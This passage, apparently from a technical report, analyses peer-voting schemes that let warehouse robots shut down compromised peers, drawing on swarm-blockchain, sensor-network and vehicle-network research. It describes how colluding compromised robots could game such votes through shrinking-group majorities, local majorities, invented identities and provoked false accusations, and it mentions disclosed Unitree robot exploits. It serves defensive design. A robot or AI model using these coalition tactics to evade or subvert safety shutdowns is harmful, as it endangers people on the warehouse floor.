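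The delay in conviction voting filters out brief errors, such as a flash of glare that affects several cameras at once. Zakir and colleagues also value it as a defence against a sudden surge of votes from colluding malicious robots. But those robots can overcome the delay by holding their votes for longer. The delay also gives a misbehaving robot time to keep moving, and robot 10 would travel 128 metres in 16 seconds. Conviction voting could still help to decide whether a stopped robot should stay out of the fleet, because that decision can wait.

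### A probation period for newcomers

The most direct test of unequal voting rights in robots is the 2026 study by Zakir and colleagues, which gave newcomers no vote until they completed a probation. It reused the tile-counting task with an open swarm, which robots could join during the mission. The white tiles lay in clusters, so honest robots' estimates varied more and these robots were easier to mistake for bad ones.

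The process has three phases:

1. **Propose.** About every eight minutes, each robot examines the recent estimates of the others. If it suspects any of them, it asks the smart contract for a vote. The contract opens one when half of the swarm has asked, with a minimum of five proposals.
2. **Vote.** Each eligible robot submits a list of the robots it suspects. The voting period lasts five blocks, which are the batches in which the ledger records new entries.
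3. **Execute.** The contract removes every robot that appears on at least half of the submitted lists and has at least five votes against it. The others then ignore its information and divide its tokens among the robots that voted it out.

If all 12 founding robots submit lists, removal takes six votes. If only eight do, it takes the minimum of five, because half would be four.

The founders could vote from the start. Newcomers could vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates to the task, and the experiments compared requirements of one and ten estimates. Most newcomers were admitted only to replace removed robots, which limited how fast an attacker could bring robots in.

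Honest robots first looked for collusion, flagging any three or more robots with identical or nearly identical estimates. If they found none, they flagged robots whose estimates were unusually far from the average. In principle, each robot could keep its detection method secret so that attackers could not adapt to it, but in the experiments all honest robots used the same method. Compromised robots voted against the honest robots whose estimates were closest to the average. "Naive" compromised robots always reported 0% white tiles, while "smart" ones reported about 9 points below the average, with a little random noise to hide their coordination.

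Zakir and colleagues simulated three situations. They did ten runs for every combination of attacker type and probation length, and each run began with 12 robots and lasted an hour.

| | Experiment 1: attackers already inside | Experiment 2: attempted takeover | Experiment 3: growing swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised robots at the start | 4 of 12 | None | None |
| New robots after each removal | 3 | 2 | 2 |
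| Other arrivals | None | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes |
| Chance that a new robot is compromised | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Average number of compromised arrivals per removal | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The last row, derived from the two settings above it, shows how harsh the tests were. In the first two experiments, each removal of a compromised robot led to more than one new compromised robot on average. No new ones arrived in the last 15 minutes of each run, which gave the swarm time to catch up.

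In the first experiment, the four compromised founders were one vote short of the minimum of five. After a single removal, there was a seven in eight chance that at least one of the three newcomers was also compromised, and with the short probation a newcomer could vote after one valid estimate. Both probation lengths eventually reduced the number of naive attackers, but with the short one the swarm removed more healthy robots and its estimate had larger errors. Smart attackers were harder to identify and still made up about a third of the swarm, although the estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the correct value.

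The second experiment produced the takeovers. With the long probation, the compromised share rose as high as 80% before falling below a third in the last 15 minutes. The newcomers outnumbered the founders but could not yet vote, so the founders could still remove them. The swarm recovered after new attackers had stopped arriving, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have recovered while they were still coming.

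With the short probation, the compromised share reached 100%. Newcomers gained the vote almost immediately and helped to remove the honest founders. Only founders could add blocks to the blockchain, and the protocol needed more than half of them, so the blockchain could stall once too many had gone. No further removals could then take effect, so the swarm recorded few removals in these runs and the compromised share stayed high.

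In the third experiment, the swarm nearly tripled in size before shrinking again. With the long probation, it ended at almost twice its original size, and the number of smart attackers fell nearly to zero. But the swarm also removed many healthy robots, especially in the runs with smart attackers. The collusion check contributed to this because honest robots' estimates become more alike as the swarm approaches the right answer, so their agreement can look like collusion.

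In all three experiments, swarms with the longer probation removed a smaller share of healthy robots than swarms with the short one, and about the same share of compromised robots or a larger one. The experiments compared only two lengths, so they don't show which length is best. A much longer probation could leave the swarm dependent on its founders, whose number can only fall.

Zakir and colleagues repeated the takeover attempt with real robots, starting with eight and allowing a maximum of 24. They adapted the procedure to the robots' short battery lives. The robots checked one another every two and a half minutes, and replacements arrived two minutes after a removal. Once 24 robots were active, no more joined, and the run continued for two more rounds of removals or at most 15 minutes. The number of robots fell in much the same way as in matching simulations. The runs show that the system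 works on real hardware, but one run for each combination of attacker and probation is too few to estimate reliably how often it fails.

The study tests exclusion in a sensing task, and its voting would be far too slow for an emergency stop. A block took at least 15 seconds, so the voting period alone lasted 75 seconds or more, and robot 10 could travel 600 metres in that time. The robots also judged one another by the numbers they reported, and a robot that reports accurate numbers can still drive dangerously.

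Probation itself is easier to apply in the warehouse. Before a new robot gets a vote, the operator could stage several faults in front of it, along with some healthy behaviour that looks odd. This would catch a bad scanner but not a compromised robot that behaves correctly until it can vote, so the threshold must still allow for some compromised voters.

### Who may change the weights

The robots in the 2026 study could vote one another out but could not change the probation length, the voting period or the minimum number of votes. Zakir and colleagues suggest that future swarms might change such rules themselves, with a larger majority than for ordinary removals and a delay during which a person could reject the change. They also describe an arrangement where people set the rules and robots vote within them.

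For a gate that controls brakes, having the warehouse operator set the weights is much safer than letting the robots vote on them. A coalition that won one vote on weights could raise its own and win every later vote. The operator should set the weights and the five-voter minimum in the same signed list that names the voters, and should keep all weights at 1 unless tests with staged faults show a large difference between robots.

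## What can compromised robots do with the vote?

A signed list of voters stops a compromised robot from increasing the weight of its own vote, but the robot keeps the ordinary vote its operator gave it. A few such robots can combine their votes to shut down healthy robots, or withhold them to keep dangerous ones running. The harm they can do depends mostly on how many robots one attacker can take over, and recent attacks on commercial robots suggest the number could be large.

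### Voting out healthy robots

A coalition of compromised robots can accuse a healthy robot until its gate applies the brakes. This works if the coalition has enough votes to meet the threshold, or if honest robots mistakenly cast the missing ones. Chan and colleagues call this a revocation attack. They point out that detectors sometimes miss a captured node, so the network cannot distinguish honest accusers from colluding ones. The main protection is a threshold higher than the number of robots an attacker could plausibly control.

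There is a proven limit on how many honest sensors compromised ones can remove by vote, but it holds only for sensors that stay in one place. Robots move, so a compromised one can eventually meet and accuse every other robot in the building. With a threshold of five votes, five compromised robots in a fleet of 100 could shut down the other 95 one by one.

False votes carry some risk for the attacker. In their 2008 simulations, Moore and colleagues compared attackers who only sent false traffic information with attackers who also accused every honest car in range. They noted that the second strategy may not suit an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Each honest car also ignored an attacker's votes once it had identified that attacker. The gate on robot 10 has no such check, so it accepts a compromised robot's votes until the operator takes that robot off the list.

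### When the group shrinks

Suppose four of the ten warehouse robots are compromised, and a shutdown requires votes from at least half of the target's peers. Each robot has nine peers, so it takes five votes to stop one, and the four compromised robots cannot shut down a healthy robot by themselves. The six healthy robots can stop a compromised one if at least five of them see it misbehave.

If one healthy robot breaks down and the operator takes it off the list, each remaining robot has eight peers, so four votes are enough to stop it. The coalition can then shut down healthy robots without hijacking any more machines.

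With H healthy and C compromised robots, each target has H + C − 1 peers. The coalition can stop a healthy robot if

C ≥ (H + C − 1) / 2, which simplifies to C ≥ H − 1

By the same reasoning, the healthy robots can stop a compromised one if H ≥ C − 1. The table assumes that every healthy robot sees the misbehaviour.

| Healthy robots | Compromised robots | Votes needed | Can the coalition stop a healthy robot? | Can the healthy robots stop a compromised one? |
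|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |

After the breakdown, each side can remove robots from the other, so the faster side wins. If the healthy robots remove a compromised robot first, five healthy robots face three compromised ones, and the coalition can no longer remove any robot. If the coalition acts first, four healthy robots face four compromised ones, and the healthy robots then need two removals in a row to be safe. If the coalition makes the first three removals, the two remaining healthy robots can't remove any robot.

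The coalition will probably be faster than the healthy robots, which have to see misbehaviour before they vote. Compromised robots can behave perfectly until the list changes and then all vote at once. If the rule leaves out robots that are charging, the coalition may only have to wait for one healthy robot to charge, rather than for a breakdown.

Requiring more than half of the peers instead of at least half helps only until the second loss. After the first loss, a shutdown takes five of eight votes, and the coalition has only four. After the second, it takes four of seven, so the coalition can order a shutdown by itself.

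A fixed threshold of five votes prevents this coalition from ever removing a robot. But if the fleet loses two healthy robots, the four healthy ones left cannot reach five votes either, so neither side can remove anyone. A dangerous robot then keeps driving until a person presses the emergency stop. This deadlock is still safer than a fleet that the coalition controls, partly because the operator can predict it. To withstand four compromised robots at a threshold of five, a fleet needs at least nine working robots. If fewer are working, the operator can slow the fleet or keep people out of the aisles.

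### Protecting one another

Compromised robots can protect a dangerous member of their coalition by staying silent, unless enough honest peers see it to reach the threshold alone. Some rules also count votes in the target's favour, which gives the coalition a stronger defence than a gate that counts only accusations, because its members can vote to clear the target. In *Local Voting Games for Misbehavior Detection in VANETs in Presence of Uncertainty* (2019), neighbours vote in turn on whether a target is malicious or benign, and the first side to reach a set number of votes decides the outcome. The malicious voters always vote against benign targets and in favour of malicious ones. If the warehouse used this rule and required five votes, four compromised robots and one mistaken honest one could clear a dangerous robot before the fifth accusation arrived.

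Honest voters may also stay silent. In the same model, a benign node abstains if it has not monitored the target or if it would lose more than it gains by voting. Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008), in *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, analysed this reluctance as a free-rider problem. Every car benefits when an attacker is removed, but only the cars that vote give anything up, so each would rather leave the voting to others. In one of their examples, three cars have detected an attacker and two votes are enough to remove it, so the first car can abstain and still benefit if the other two vote.

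Robots that belong to one warehouse have no reason to save their votes, but robots from several owners might, especially if voting uses up tokens or a quota. When some honest robots don't vote, a coalition of compromised robots needs fewer members to protect a dangerous robot from shutdown.

### A local majority that moves

If the threshold is a share of the robots nearby, compromised robots need a majority only around their target. Five compromised robots are a small minority in a fleet of 100, but they can outvote four honest robots in a quiet aisle. After stopping those four, they can drive to the next aisle and do the same.

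Many vehicle schemes assume a local honest majority, meaning that more than half of the cars within direct radio range are honest. Van der Heijden and colleagues call this assumption the most significant limitation of some kinds of misbehaviour detection. They also cite Liu and colleagues (not the team that designed the vindication scheme), who argued that local honest majorities are less likely than the schemes assume and that an attacker can fake a majority by using several pseudonyms at once.

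Moore and colleagues thought that most attackers couldn't realistically control 10% of a country's cars, but that a capable attacker could realistically control 10% of the cars in one area. They therefore included up to 15 compromised cars among the 150 in their simulations.

The objection is weaker for robots in one respect, because a fixed list of voters rules out extra pseudonyms. But an attacker can gather a local majority more easily with hijacked robots, which go where the attacker sends them, than with compromised cars, which usually go where their drivers take them.

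A fixed minimum number of votes is again the main protection. The warehouse also has an advantage over a road network, because its dispatch software gives every robot a job. Compromised robots can report false positions while they gather in an aisle, but their crates will arrive late, and the operator should be suspicious if five robots are late at the same time.

Some checks need no majority, such as checking whether a robot could have moved between its reported positions without exceeding its top speed. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the limits can stay just inside them, but that such checks still restrict what the attacker can report. An actuator gate could likewise enforce a top speed without waiting for votes.

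### Invented identities

A Sybil attack works if the attacker can get extra identities that the gate accepts. Cars are vulnerable because each carries several pseudonyms. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that many designers assume an attacker has only one to three valid pseudonyms per vehicle. Even under that assumption, two compromised cars could cast up to six votes.

In an open swarm, which has no fixed list of voters, a probation period only delays the votes of fake robots. MIT researchers tried to recognise fake robots by their radio signals instead. MIT News' *Security for multirobot systems* describes their 2017 journal article on this method.

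A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls and other objects. The signal's strength from each direction forms a fingerprint that depends on where the transmitter is. If several supposed robots have the same fingerprint, one transmitter is probably sending all their messages.

Measuring signal directions usually takes a bulky set of antennas. The MIT team used two, about 20 centimetres apart, on a small autonomous helicopter that hovered and turned on the spot to imitate a larger set. Because the measurements are imperfect, the system gives suspicious messages less weight instead of discarding them, so two honest robots with similar fingerprints keep some influence. The reduction grows with the estimated likelihood that the messages share a source.

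The test task was coverage, in which robots spread out to serve an area and each robot's "vote" is its reported position. In the theoretical analysis, the robots ended up within 3 centimetres of their correct positions even when the attack affected 75% of them. The team then checked the theory with the helicopter and a set of Wi-Fi transmitters. The earlier experiments in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used flying and wheeled robots, and the system detected more than 96% of the fake robots.

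These results concern where robots position themselves. Using fingerprints in a shutdown vote would raise new problems. If robot 3 relays signed votes from four peers behind a shelf, all the votes arrive with robot 3's fingerprint, and the gate would wrongly discount them. The gate would also need its own antennas and signal processing, because a hijacked main computer could falsify the measurements. Fingerprints would not protect against an attacker who controls five real robots, because each robot has its own transmitter.

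### Provoking honest robots

Compromised robots without enough votes can try to get the rest from honest robots. If two are compromised and the threshold is five votes, they need three more. Compromised robot 6 could pull out in front of robot 4 and force it to swerve from its lane in view of robots 1, 3 and 7. Those three would then vote against robot 4 because they saw it leave its lane.

The same trick can make an honest accuser look dishonest. Suppose robot 6 misbehaves where only robot 3 can see it, so nobody confirms robot 3's accusation. If this happened repeatedly in Chan and colleagues' scheme, robot 3 would risk removal.

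They proposed letting nodes vote only on events that all the target's neighbours can observe, and suggested very obvious misbehaviour such as repeated junk transmissions or a long radio silence. The warehouse could similarly require that at least five robots be able to see an event before any of them votes on it. With a threshold of five votes, this rule would rarely prevent a shutdown that could otherwise have happened, but it would weaken a gate that slows the robot on the first vote.

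This rule doesn't protect robot 4, because several peers saw it swerve. The detectors can ignore a swerve that lasts only a moment. The operator can also look for patterns in the gates' logs. If robot 6 was directly in front of the target before each of the last three stops, robot 6 is worth inspecting.

### One flaw in every robot

All these defences depend on the attacker controlling only a few robots. That is plausible if each takeover requires separate work, such as opening a robot's case to steal its key, but much less plausible if every robot runs the same software, because a method that works on one will probably work on the rest.

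Suppose each of robot 10's nine peers has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are compromised is then about one in 82 million. But if an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that can be used to compromise all nine, the chance that at least five are compromised is at least one in 100.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of two four-legged and two humanoid models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), they called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

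The evidence for spread between robots was weaker than the evidence for the flaw itself. The proof of concept that Makris described only rebooted a robot. In the vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total but marked the flaw as not automatable. The record includes no explanation for the "not automatable" rating, which is hard to reconcile with a self-spreading attack.

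Shared keys made the flaw more serious. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that the whole fleet used the same built-in encryption keys, so learning them from one robot helped an attacker against all the others. They still considered the security architecture of the G1, one of the humanoids, the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so other manufacturers have little reason to assume that their robots are safer.

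Olivier Laflamme provided better evidence of spread in 2026, when he found new flaws in the G1 and showed that a compromised robot could attack another one nearby. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room, so how far an infection would travel is unknown. Unitree closed a related weakness in its cloud service by early August, but problems in the robot's own software take longer to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the Bluetooth flaws as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. When Laflamme published the details on 27 August, no firmware version had been confirmed to fix the flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

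Neither case involved robots that vote, and nobody demonstrated the takeover of a large fleet. But they show that an operator should not assume that only a few robots could be compromised. If every compromised robot took over another each minute, one would become eight in three minutes. That would be enough to meet a threshold of five, and probably too fast for an operator to react.

Trusted hardware only partly solves this problem. It can keep an attacker from copying a robot's voting key, but van der Heijden and colleagues point out that a car's security module will sign whatever the car's software sends it, because it cannot detect whether someone has manipulated the message. An attacker who hijacks a robot can therefore cast false votes with valid signatures without learning the key. If all ten robots are compromised, no honest voters remain, and the operator has to rely on emergency-stop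 buttons with their own circuits.

### Varied software

The operator can reduce the risk of losing every robot at once by running different software on different robots, but each group needs to be smaller than the voting threshold. In a fleet of ten with a threshold of five, two groups of five would still give an attacker five votes through a single flaw, enough to stop the other half of the fleet. With groups of four, three and three, one flaw compromises at most four robots, too few to stop any others. The six healthy robots can still stop those four if at least five of them see the danger.

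Different robot models may share software. According to GCVE, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same codebase, although some walk on two legs and others on four. An operator who buys two models to spread the risk should ask the manufacturer which components, including the Bluetooth and update software, the models share.

Maintaining three systems costs more than maintaining one because each needs its own tests and security updates. A small warehouse may find this too expensive, but it could still install updates on three or four robots at a time, so that a malicious or faulty update does not reach five voters before anyone notices. However, rolling out an urgent security fix slowly leaves the remaining robots exposed for longer.

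### Limits on the number of stops

The operator can also limit how many robots each voter may accuse in a given period. If c compromised robots may each accuse q targets an hour, and a shutdown takes t votes, they can stop at most

c × q / t

healthy robots an hour without help from honest mistakes. In a fleet of 100 with a threshold of five, a limit of one accusation an hour would let five compromised robots stop only one healthy robot an hour. That gives the operator time to notice before the coalition has stopped many machines.

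The same limit restricts honest robots. In the fleet of ten with four compromised members, stopping all four takes 20 votes. If each of the six healthy robots could accuse only three targets an hour, they would cast at most 18 votes in that time, so the limit would have to be at least four. But a limit of four would also let a coalition of five stop four of the other five robots within the hour. Limits are therefore much more useful in large fleets than in small ones.

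A gate cannot limit how many different robots a voter accuses, because it receives only the votes against its own robot. Each voter's trusted chip would have to count the targets and stop signing accusations once the voter reached its limit. Renewing a vote against the same target should not count again. Raya and colleagues suggested a similar quota for cars that shrinks with each vote, and used it in their model as an example of what a car gives up by voting. A lifetime quota would penalise robots that happened to see many faults, so an hourly limit is better.

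A separate limit can apply to the whole fleet. The warehouse might allow two shutdowns by vote in an hour and require a person to confirm any further ones. Several shutdowns in quick succession may be justified, but they may also mean that compromised robots are voting together or that a shared fault is producing false votes.

If the operator takes 30 seconds to confirm a stop, robot 10 could travel 240 metres at full speed. The gate should therefore slow the robot to 1 metre per second as soon as the fifth vote arrives, which reduces the distance to about 30 metres. Otherwise a coalition of compromised robots could use up the two automatic stops on healthy robots, then let a dangerous one drive at full speed while the operator decides.

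Each gate would also need authenticated messages from the other gates to count how many robots have already stopped. If those messages don't arrive, the gate should brake on the fifth vote as usual, although the limit would then fail against an attacker who could selectively block them. The person who confirms a stop should check a fixed camera or look into the aisle, because compromised robots can falsify their positions on the control-room screen. If the cause is still unclear after a third successful vote in an hour, it is safer in a warehouse with people on foot to stop the whole fleet with the emergency button.

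## Can false accusations be made costly to the accuser?

A limit on accusations slows a coalition, but an accuser still loses nothing by making a false one. Under mutual removal, an accuser has to leave the network with its target. Milder schemes take away only part of the accuser's standing, or give it back if the accusation was right. Nearly all this work is about exclusion from sensor, vehicle and military networks, so the schemes need some changes before they can control a robot's brakes.

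### One note removes two nodes

*Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) describes a scheme in which the accuser is removed from the network along with its target. A node that detects misbehaviour signs and broadcasts a note containing its own identity and the target's. The other nodes check the signature, blacklist both nodes and delete the keys they share with either one. Clulow and Moore took the idea from the samurai of medieval Japan, who were prepared to kill themselves for their clan, and compared it to bees, which die after stinging an intruder.

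One witness is enough, so no further votes are needed. Signing uses a lot of energy on a small sensor, but this hardly matters because it is the node's last computation for the network. A compromised node can also send a signed note, but only once, so it can remove at most one healthy node.

Clulow and Moore listed five conditions under which the exchange makes sense. The warehouse meets some of them better than others.

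| Condition | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| An attacker gains less by removing one healthy node than by keeping a compromised one in the network | Usually true if the robots are interchangeable |
| Honest nodes share a common interest | True if one company owns them all |
| Nobody has proof that everyone can check | Usually true, because robots do not sign their movements |
| Two honest nodes are unlikely to accuse each other | Doubtful, because detectors make mistakes |
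| It is hard to prevent false accusations | True |

The third condition is there because a sacrifice is pointless when the evidence is enough to prove misbehavior. If robot 10 has signed two contradictory messages, its peers can exclude it without the accuser sacrificing anything.

Exclusion automatically penalizes the accuser, since every node that accepts the note ignores both parties. A shutdown doesn't, because the gate on robot 10 can brake robot 10 but has no control over robot 3. A compromised robot 3 could send its note, keep driving and accuse another robot. The trusted chip on robot 3 would therefore have to stop robot 3's own motors before signing the note, and refuse to sign a second one.

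### Baiting attacks

An attacker can try to eliminate more than one honest node for each compromised node it loses. In what Moore and colleagues call a flypaper attack, the attacker has a compromised node misbehave in view of many honest nodes, hoping that several will sacrifice themselves at once. If a base station handles the notes, it accepts one and discards the rest. Without a base station, the nodes need two rules.

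The random-delay rule makes each witness wait for a random time before sending its note. If it receives another note against the same target in the meantime, it drops its own. Suppose five peers see robot 10 misbehave, each waits up to two seconds, and a note takes a tenth of a second to arrive. The chance that two or more of them send notes is

1 − (1 − 0.1 / 2)⁵ ≈ 23%

Waiting up to ten seconds cuts this to 5%. But the first note then goes out after 1.7 seconds on average instead of 0.3, and robot 10 covers 13 metres in that time instead of less than 3.

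The earliest-timestamp rule handles the remaining cases. Nodes wait long enough for all the notes to arrive, then act only on the one with the earliest timestamp, so the other accusers stay in the network. An actuator gate could improve on this by braking the target when the first valid note arrives and waiting only to choose which accuser to remove.

In a trolling attack, the same bad identity appears in several places, perhaps because accomplices reuse it or because the attacker flies over the network with a transmitter. The timestamp rule still works if nodes wait long enough for notes to cross the whole network. It fails if the attacker can split the network, because each part then loses an accuser. Moore and colleagues suggest restoring every accuser except the earliest once the parts reconnect. This requires nodes to keep the notes and use a blacklist instead of deleting keys, which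 would be hard to restore.

Extra notes also use battery power and radio time. Moore and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 nodes averaging 60 neighbours each. A single note makes every node check one signature and send one broadcast. Two simultaneous notes raised the workload by about half. Most further notes added less than the one before, and the total stayed within a small multiple of the normal work. Baiting therefore adds some work in a connected network, but it doesn't multiply the losses.

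### What a correct accusation costs

Losing a cheap sensor to remove a compromised one is often worthwhile. A warehouse robot is much more expensive, and under mutual removal even a correct accusation takes the healthy accuser out of service. If two of ten robots are compromised, removing both this way leaves six healthy robots at work instead of eight.

Trading one accuser for one target is worse when the machines differ in value. Moore and colleagues warn that an attacker could use cheap nodes to remove important ones. For example, a hijacked floor scrubber could stop the only forklift in the building. Clulow and Moore say that a tiny sensor must not be able to remove a base station, and suggest other ratios, such as two accusers for one target. They also propose sending reinforcements to an area where nodes have removed one another, in case the attacker is trying to create a local majority.

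Honest mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example of good detectors, that each peer wrongly accuses a given healthy robot once in 720 hours. Ten robots form 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of accuser and target, so the fleet would produce a false accusation every eight hours. Each would stop two healthy robots, the accuser and the target. If stopping a robot instead took five votes within an hour, the same detectors would wrongly stop a given robot about once in 35 million years.

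Moore and colleagues suggest two ways to handle uncertain evidence. A node can add up its suspicions and act only when they reach a total of 1, for example after one observation that is 70% likely to be misbehaviour and another that is 40% likely. Alternatively, several uncertain nodes can form a pact in which each announces how sure it is and a weighted lottery decides which of them must sacrifice itself.

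A pact could be combined with an ordinary threshold. The gate would still require five votes, but one of the five voters would stop along with the target. A coalition of compromised robots would lose one member for each healthy robot it stopped, and could stop no more once it had fewer than five members. With c compromised robots and a threshold of t, it could stop at most c − t + 1 healthy ones. The table shows how many healthy robots a coalition could stop in a fleet of 100 if honest robots make no mistakes.

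| Compromised robots | Five votes | Mutual removal | Five votes, and one voter stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 6 |

Mutual removal works less well than voting when the coalition is small and much better when it is large. Combining the two does at least as well as either alone in every row, and better than both once the coalition has five members. The combination would also work if the chosen voter lost only its vote until someone had inspected the target, so a healthy robot could keep carrying crates. But every gate would have to receive notice of the lost vote before the robot tried to vote elsewhere.

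### Abstain, vote or sacrifice

A penalty for accusing that deters liars may also deter honest accusers. In their 2008 game, Raya and colleagues worked out what selfish cars would do if each could abstain, vote or sacrifice itself. The players are the cars that have detected an attacker. They act in the order they get access to the radio channel, and each knows what the earlier cars did.

The game measures costs in pseudonyms, a car's temporary identities, because each car has only a limited supply. Abstaining costs nothing, and voting costs v, which is less than 1. A sacrifice costs 1 because the car gives up its current pseudonym. If the attacker stays, every player also bears a cost c.

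Raya and colleagues found the equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the last player. In this equilibrium, no car could lower its own cost by acting differently at any point in the game.

| Cost of leaving the attacker alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Less than a vote (c < v) | Everyone abstains and the attacker stays |
| More than a vote but less than a pseudonym (v < c < 1) | Cars abstain while enough others remain to supply the votes, and the last ones needed vote |
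| More than a pseudonym (c > 1) | Everyone abstains except the last car, which sacrifices itself |

In every case where the cars remove the attacker, the earlier players free-ride and leave the job to the last ones who can still do it. On a real road, those cars may have driven away by then. When Raya and colleagues simulated this version, the cars removed nobody.

They then let the harm grow by an amount δ with each turn that the attacker remains. Waiting now has a price. If r more votes are needed, voting is cheaper than a sacrifice as long as

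v + (r − 1) × δ < 1

With the paper's values of v = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, this holds for up to ten missing votes. If enough players remain, the first car votes immediately. If too many votes are missing, sacrifice is the better way to remove the attacker, but a car will still abstain if another can make the sacrifice soon enough.

Raya and colleagues also calculated how many votes to require. They added the number of turns that n votes take to the number of healthy cars that M attackers could remove:

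cost = n + M / n

This is lowest when n, the number of votes needed to remove a car, is the square root of M, the number of attackers. With nine attackers, the threshold should therefore be three votes. The calculation assumes that each attacker can vote only once. If attackers can vote repeatedly, nine of them can remove every healthy car they meet, because they can always cast the three votes needed. A robot fleet should therefore not use this formula unless it strictly limits how many times each robot can vote.

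In the resulting protocol, RevoGame, each car estimates the numbers again before every move. Raya and colleagues simulated it with 303 cars in Manhattan, of which 5% to 30% were attackers working together. They compared it with sacrifice alone and with a fixed threshold of five votes.

RevoGame and sacrifice both removed attackers efficiently, but sacrifice lost many more healthy cars. RevoGame was the fastest and usually needed just one vote. Fixed voting was the slowest. It protected healthy cars best when attackers were few, but did badly when there were many because too few honest detectors were left to reach five votes.

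That result applies more to traffic than to robots. The removals were local and temporary, and a central authority would decide later whether to make them permanent. The simulated detectors also had to be very accurate. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, cars could remove many healthy neighbours, so Raya and colleagues used 0.01%. Even then, two healthy cars in constant contact, each sending a message every 0.3 seconds, would produce a false identification about every 25 minutes. This is a bigger problem for warehouse robots, which work side by side all day, than for cars, which pass one another in seconds.

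### Rewards for honest accusers

A scheme that penalizes accusers in advance can undo the penalty for those who were right. Reidt, Srivatsa and Balfe (2009), in *The fable of the bees*, designed such incentives for mutual removal, in which the accuser is removed along with the accused. Chen, Patankar and colleagues, in *Zigzag* (2013), compare schemes using a network of ten nodes in which one honest node accuses another by mistake. The network loses both nodes under the scheme of Raya and colleagues, whereas under that of Reidt and colleagues it gets one back and permanently loses the other.

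Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues (2011), in *OREN*, pay for votes as well as sacrifices. They had two objections to the 2008 game. Cars may be unable to estimate the numbers it depends on, and they may lose contact before they can watch one another's moves. In their version, all cars choose at the same time. If the removal succeeds, a car that voted receives

b − v − e

where b is the reward, v is the cost of the vote and e stands for the risk that colluding attackers retaliate. If it fails, the voter gets no reward and bears the harm from the attacker too. The cars send a report to the certificate authority when they next connect, and the authority can punish those that spread false accusations.

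A reward can be too generous. *Local Voting Games for Misbehavior Detection in VANETs in Presence of Uncertainty* simulated 40 nodes in an area 625 metres square, where nodes could vote for a target as well as against it. Honest nodes that were monitoring detected 95% of the attacks on them, but an attacker could avoid attacking some of its neighbours so that they would vote in its favour.

With small rewards, too few nodes voted to reach a decision. Moderate rewards raised the share of correct decisions. Larger rewards made wrong decisions more common, because nodes that the attacker had not attacked voted in its favour to collect the reward. Correct decisions also fell sharply once more than about 30% of the nodes were malicious, because honest nodes then did better by abstaining.

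Robots with a single owner don't need rewards, which would only give them a reason to vote when the evidence is poor. Rewards make more sense where robots from several companies share a building. Some swarm schemes impose a similar penalty by taking away tokens, but the majority acts as judge instead of an authority.

### Partial and temporary penalties

Zigzag makes the penalty smaller and lets an authority reverse it. Every node has a trust value between 0 and 1. When one node accuses another, both lose the same amount:

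loss = β × (accuser's trust) × (target's trust)

The accuser chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to how serious the misbehaviour looks. If the accuser and the accused both have a trust of 0.8 and β is 0.5, each loses 0.32 and drops to 0.48. If the accuser's trust is instead 0.2, each loses 0.08. A node with low trust can therefore do little damage, but its honest accusations also have little effect.

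A node with reduced trust stays in the network with fewer privileges. It may, for example, receive keys only for the less secret messages. From time to time an authority, such as a commander in a military network, collects evidence and reviews the accusations. If the authority upholds an accusation, the accuser gets its trust back plus a bonus equal to a fraction γ of the trust the target lost. If it rejects the accusation, only the target gets its trust back.

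The bonus has to stay below the target's loss. Otherwise two compromised nodes could raise their trust by accusing each other. But a small bonus demands a good judge. An honest accuser gains on average only if

γ × P(correct ruling) > P(wrong ruling)

With γ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used in much of their analysis, the authority has to rule correctly in more than 91% of cases.

A simulation of 80 honest and 20 malicious nodes compared Zigzag with complete mutual removal. The nodes' detectors had error rates of 5%, and the authority's rulings had error rates of 20%. After three reviews, the malicious nodes' average trust was almost zero under complete removal and about 0.05 under Zigzag, low enough to count as removed. Honest nodes kept far more of their trust under Zigzag, because they lost only part of it after a mistaken accusation. Lowering β protected honest nodes further but slowed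 the removal of attackers.

The authority's review of an accusation can come too late to protect an honest node. In another simulation, malicious nodes together targeted one honest node after another and disabled many of them in the first couple of rounds. The authority's rulings eventually weakened the attackers. Attackers did best when they misbehaved only about 20% of the time, because the authority found mild misbehaviour hard to judge.

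A gate can limit a robot's speed without shutting it down. In an earlier design, the gate slowed a robot to 1 metre per second on the first vote against it, so one compromised robot could slow the whole fleet by accusing everyone. If the accuser also had to slow down, and its trusted chip allowed it only one open accusation, it could slow only one peer at a time. A full stop would still require five votes.

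Honest robots would lose little working time. Suppose the fleet of ten produces one false accusation every eight hours, and an operator clears both robots within half an hour. Even if both did no work while they waited, the fleet would lose one robot-hour out of 80, or about 1% of its working time. With permanent removal, only about four of the ten robots would still be working after two days.

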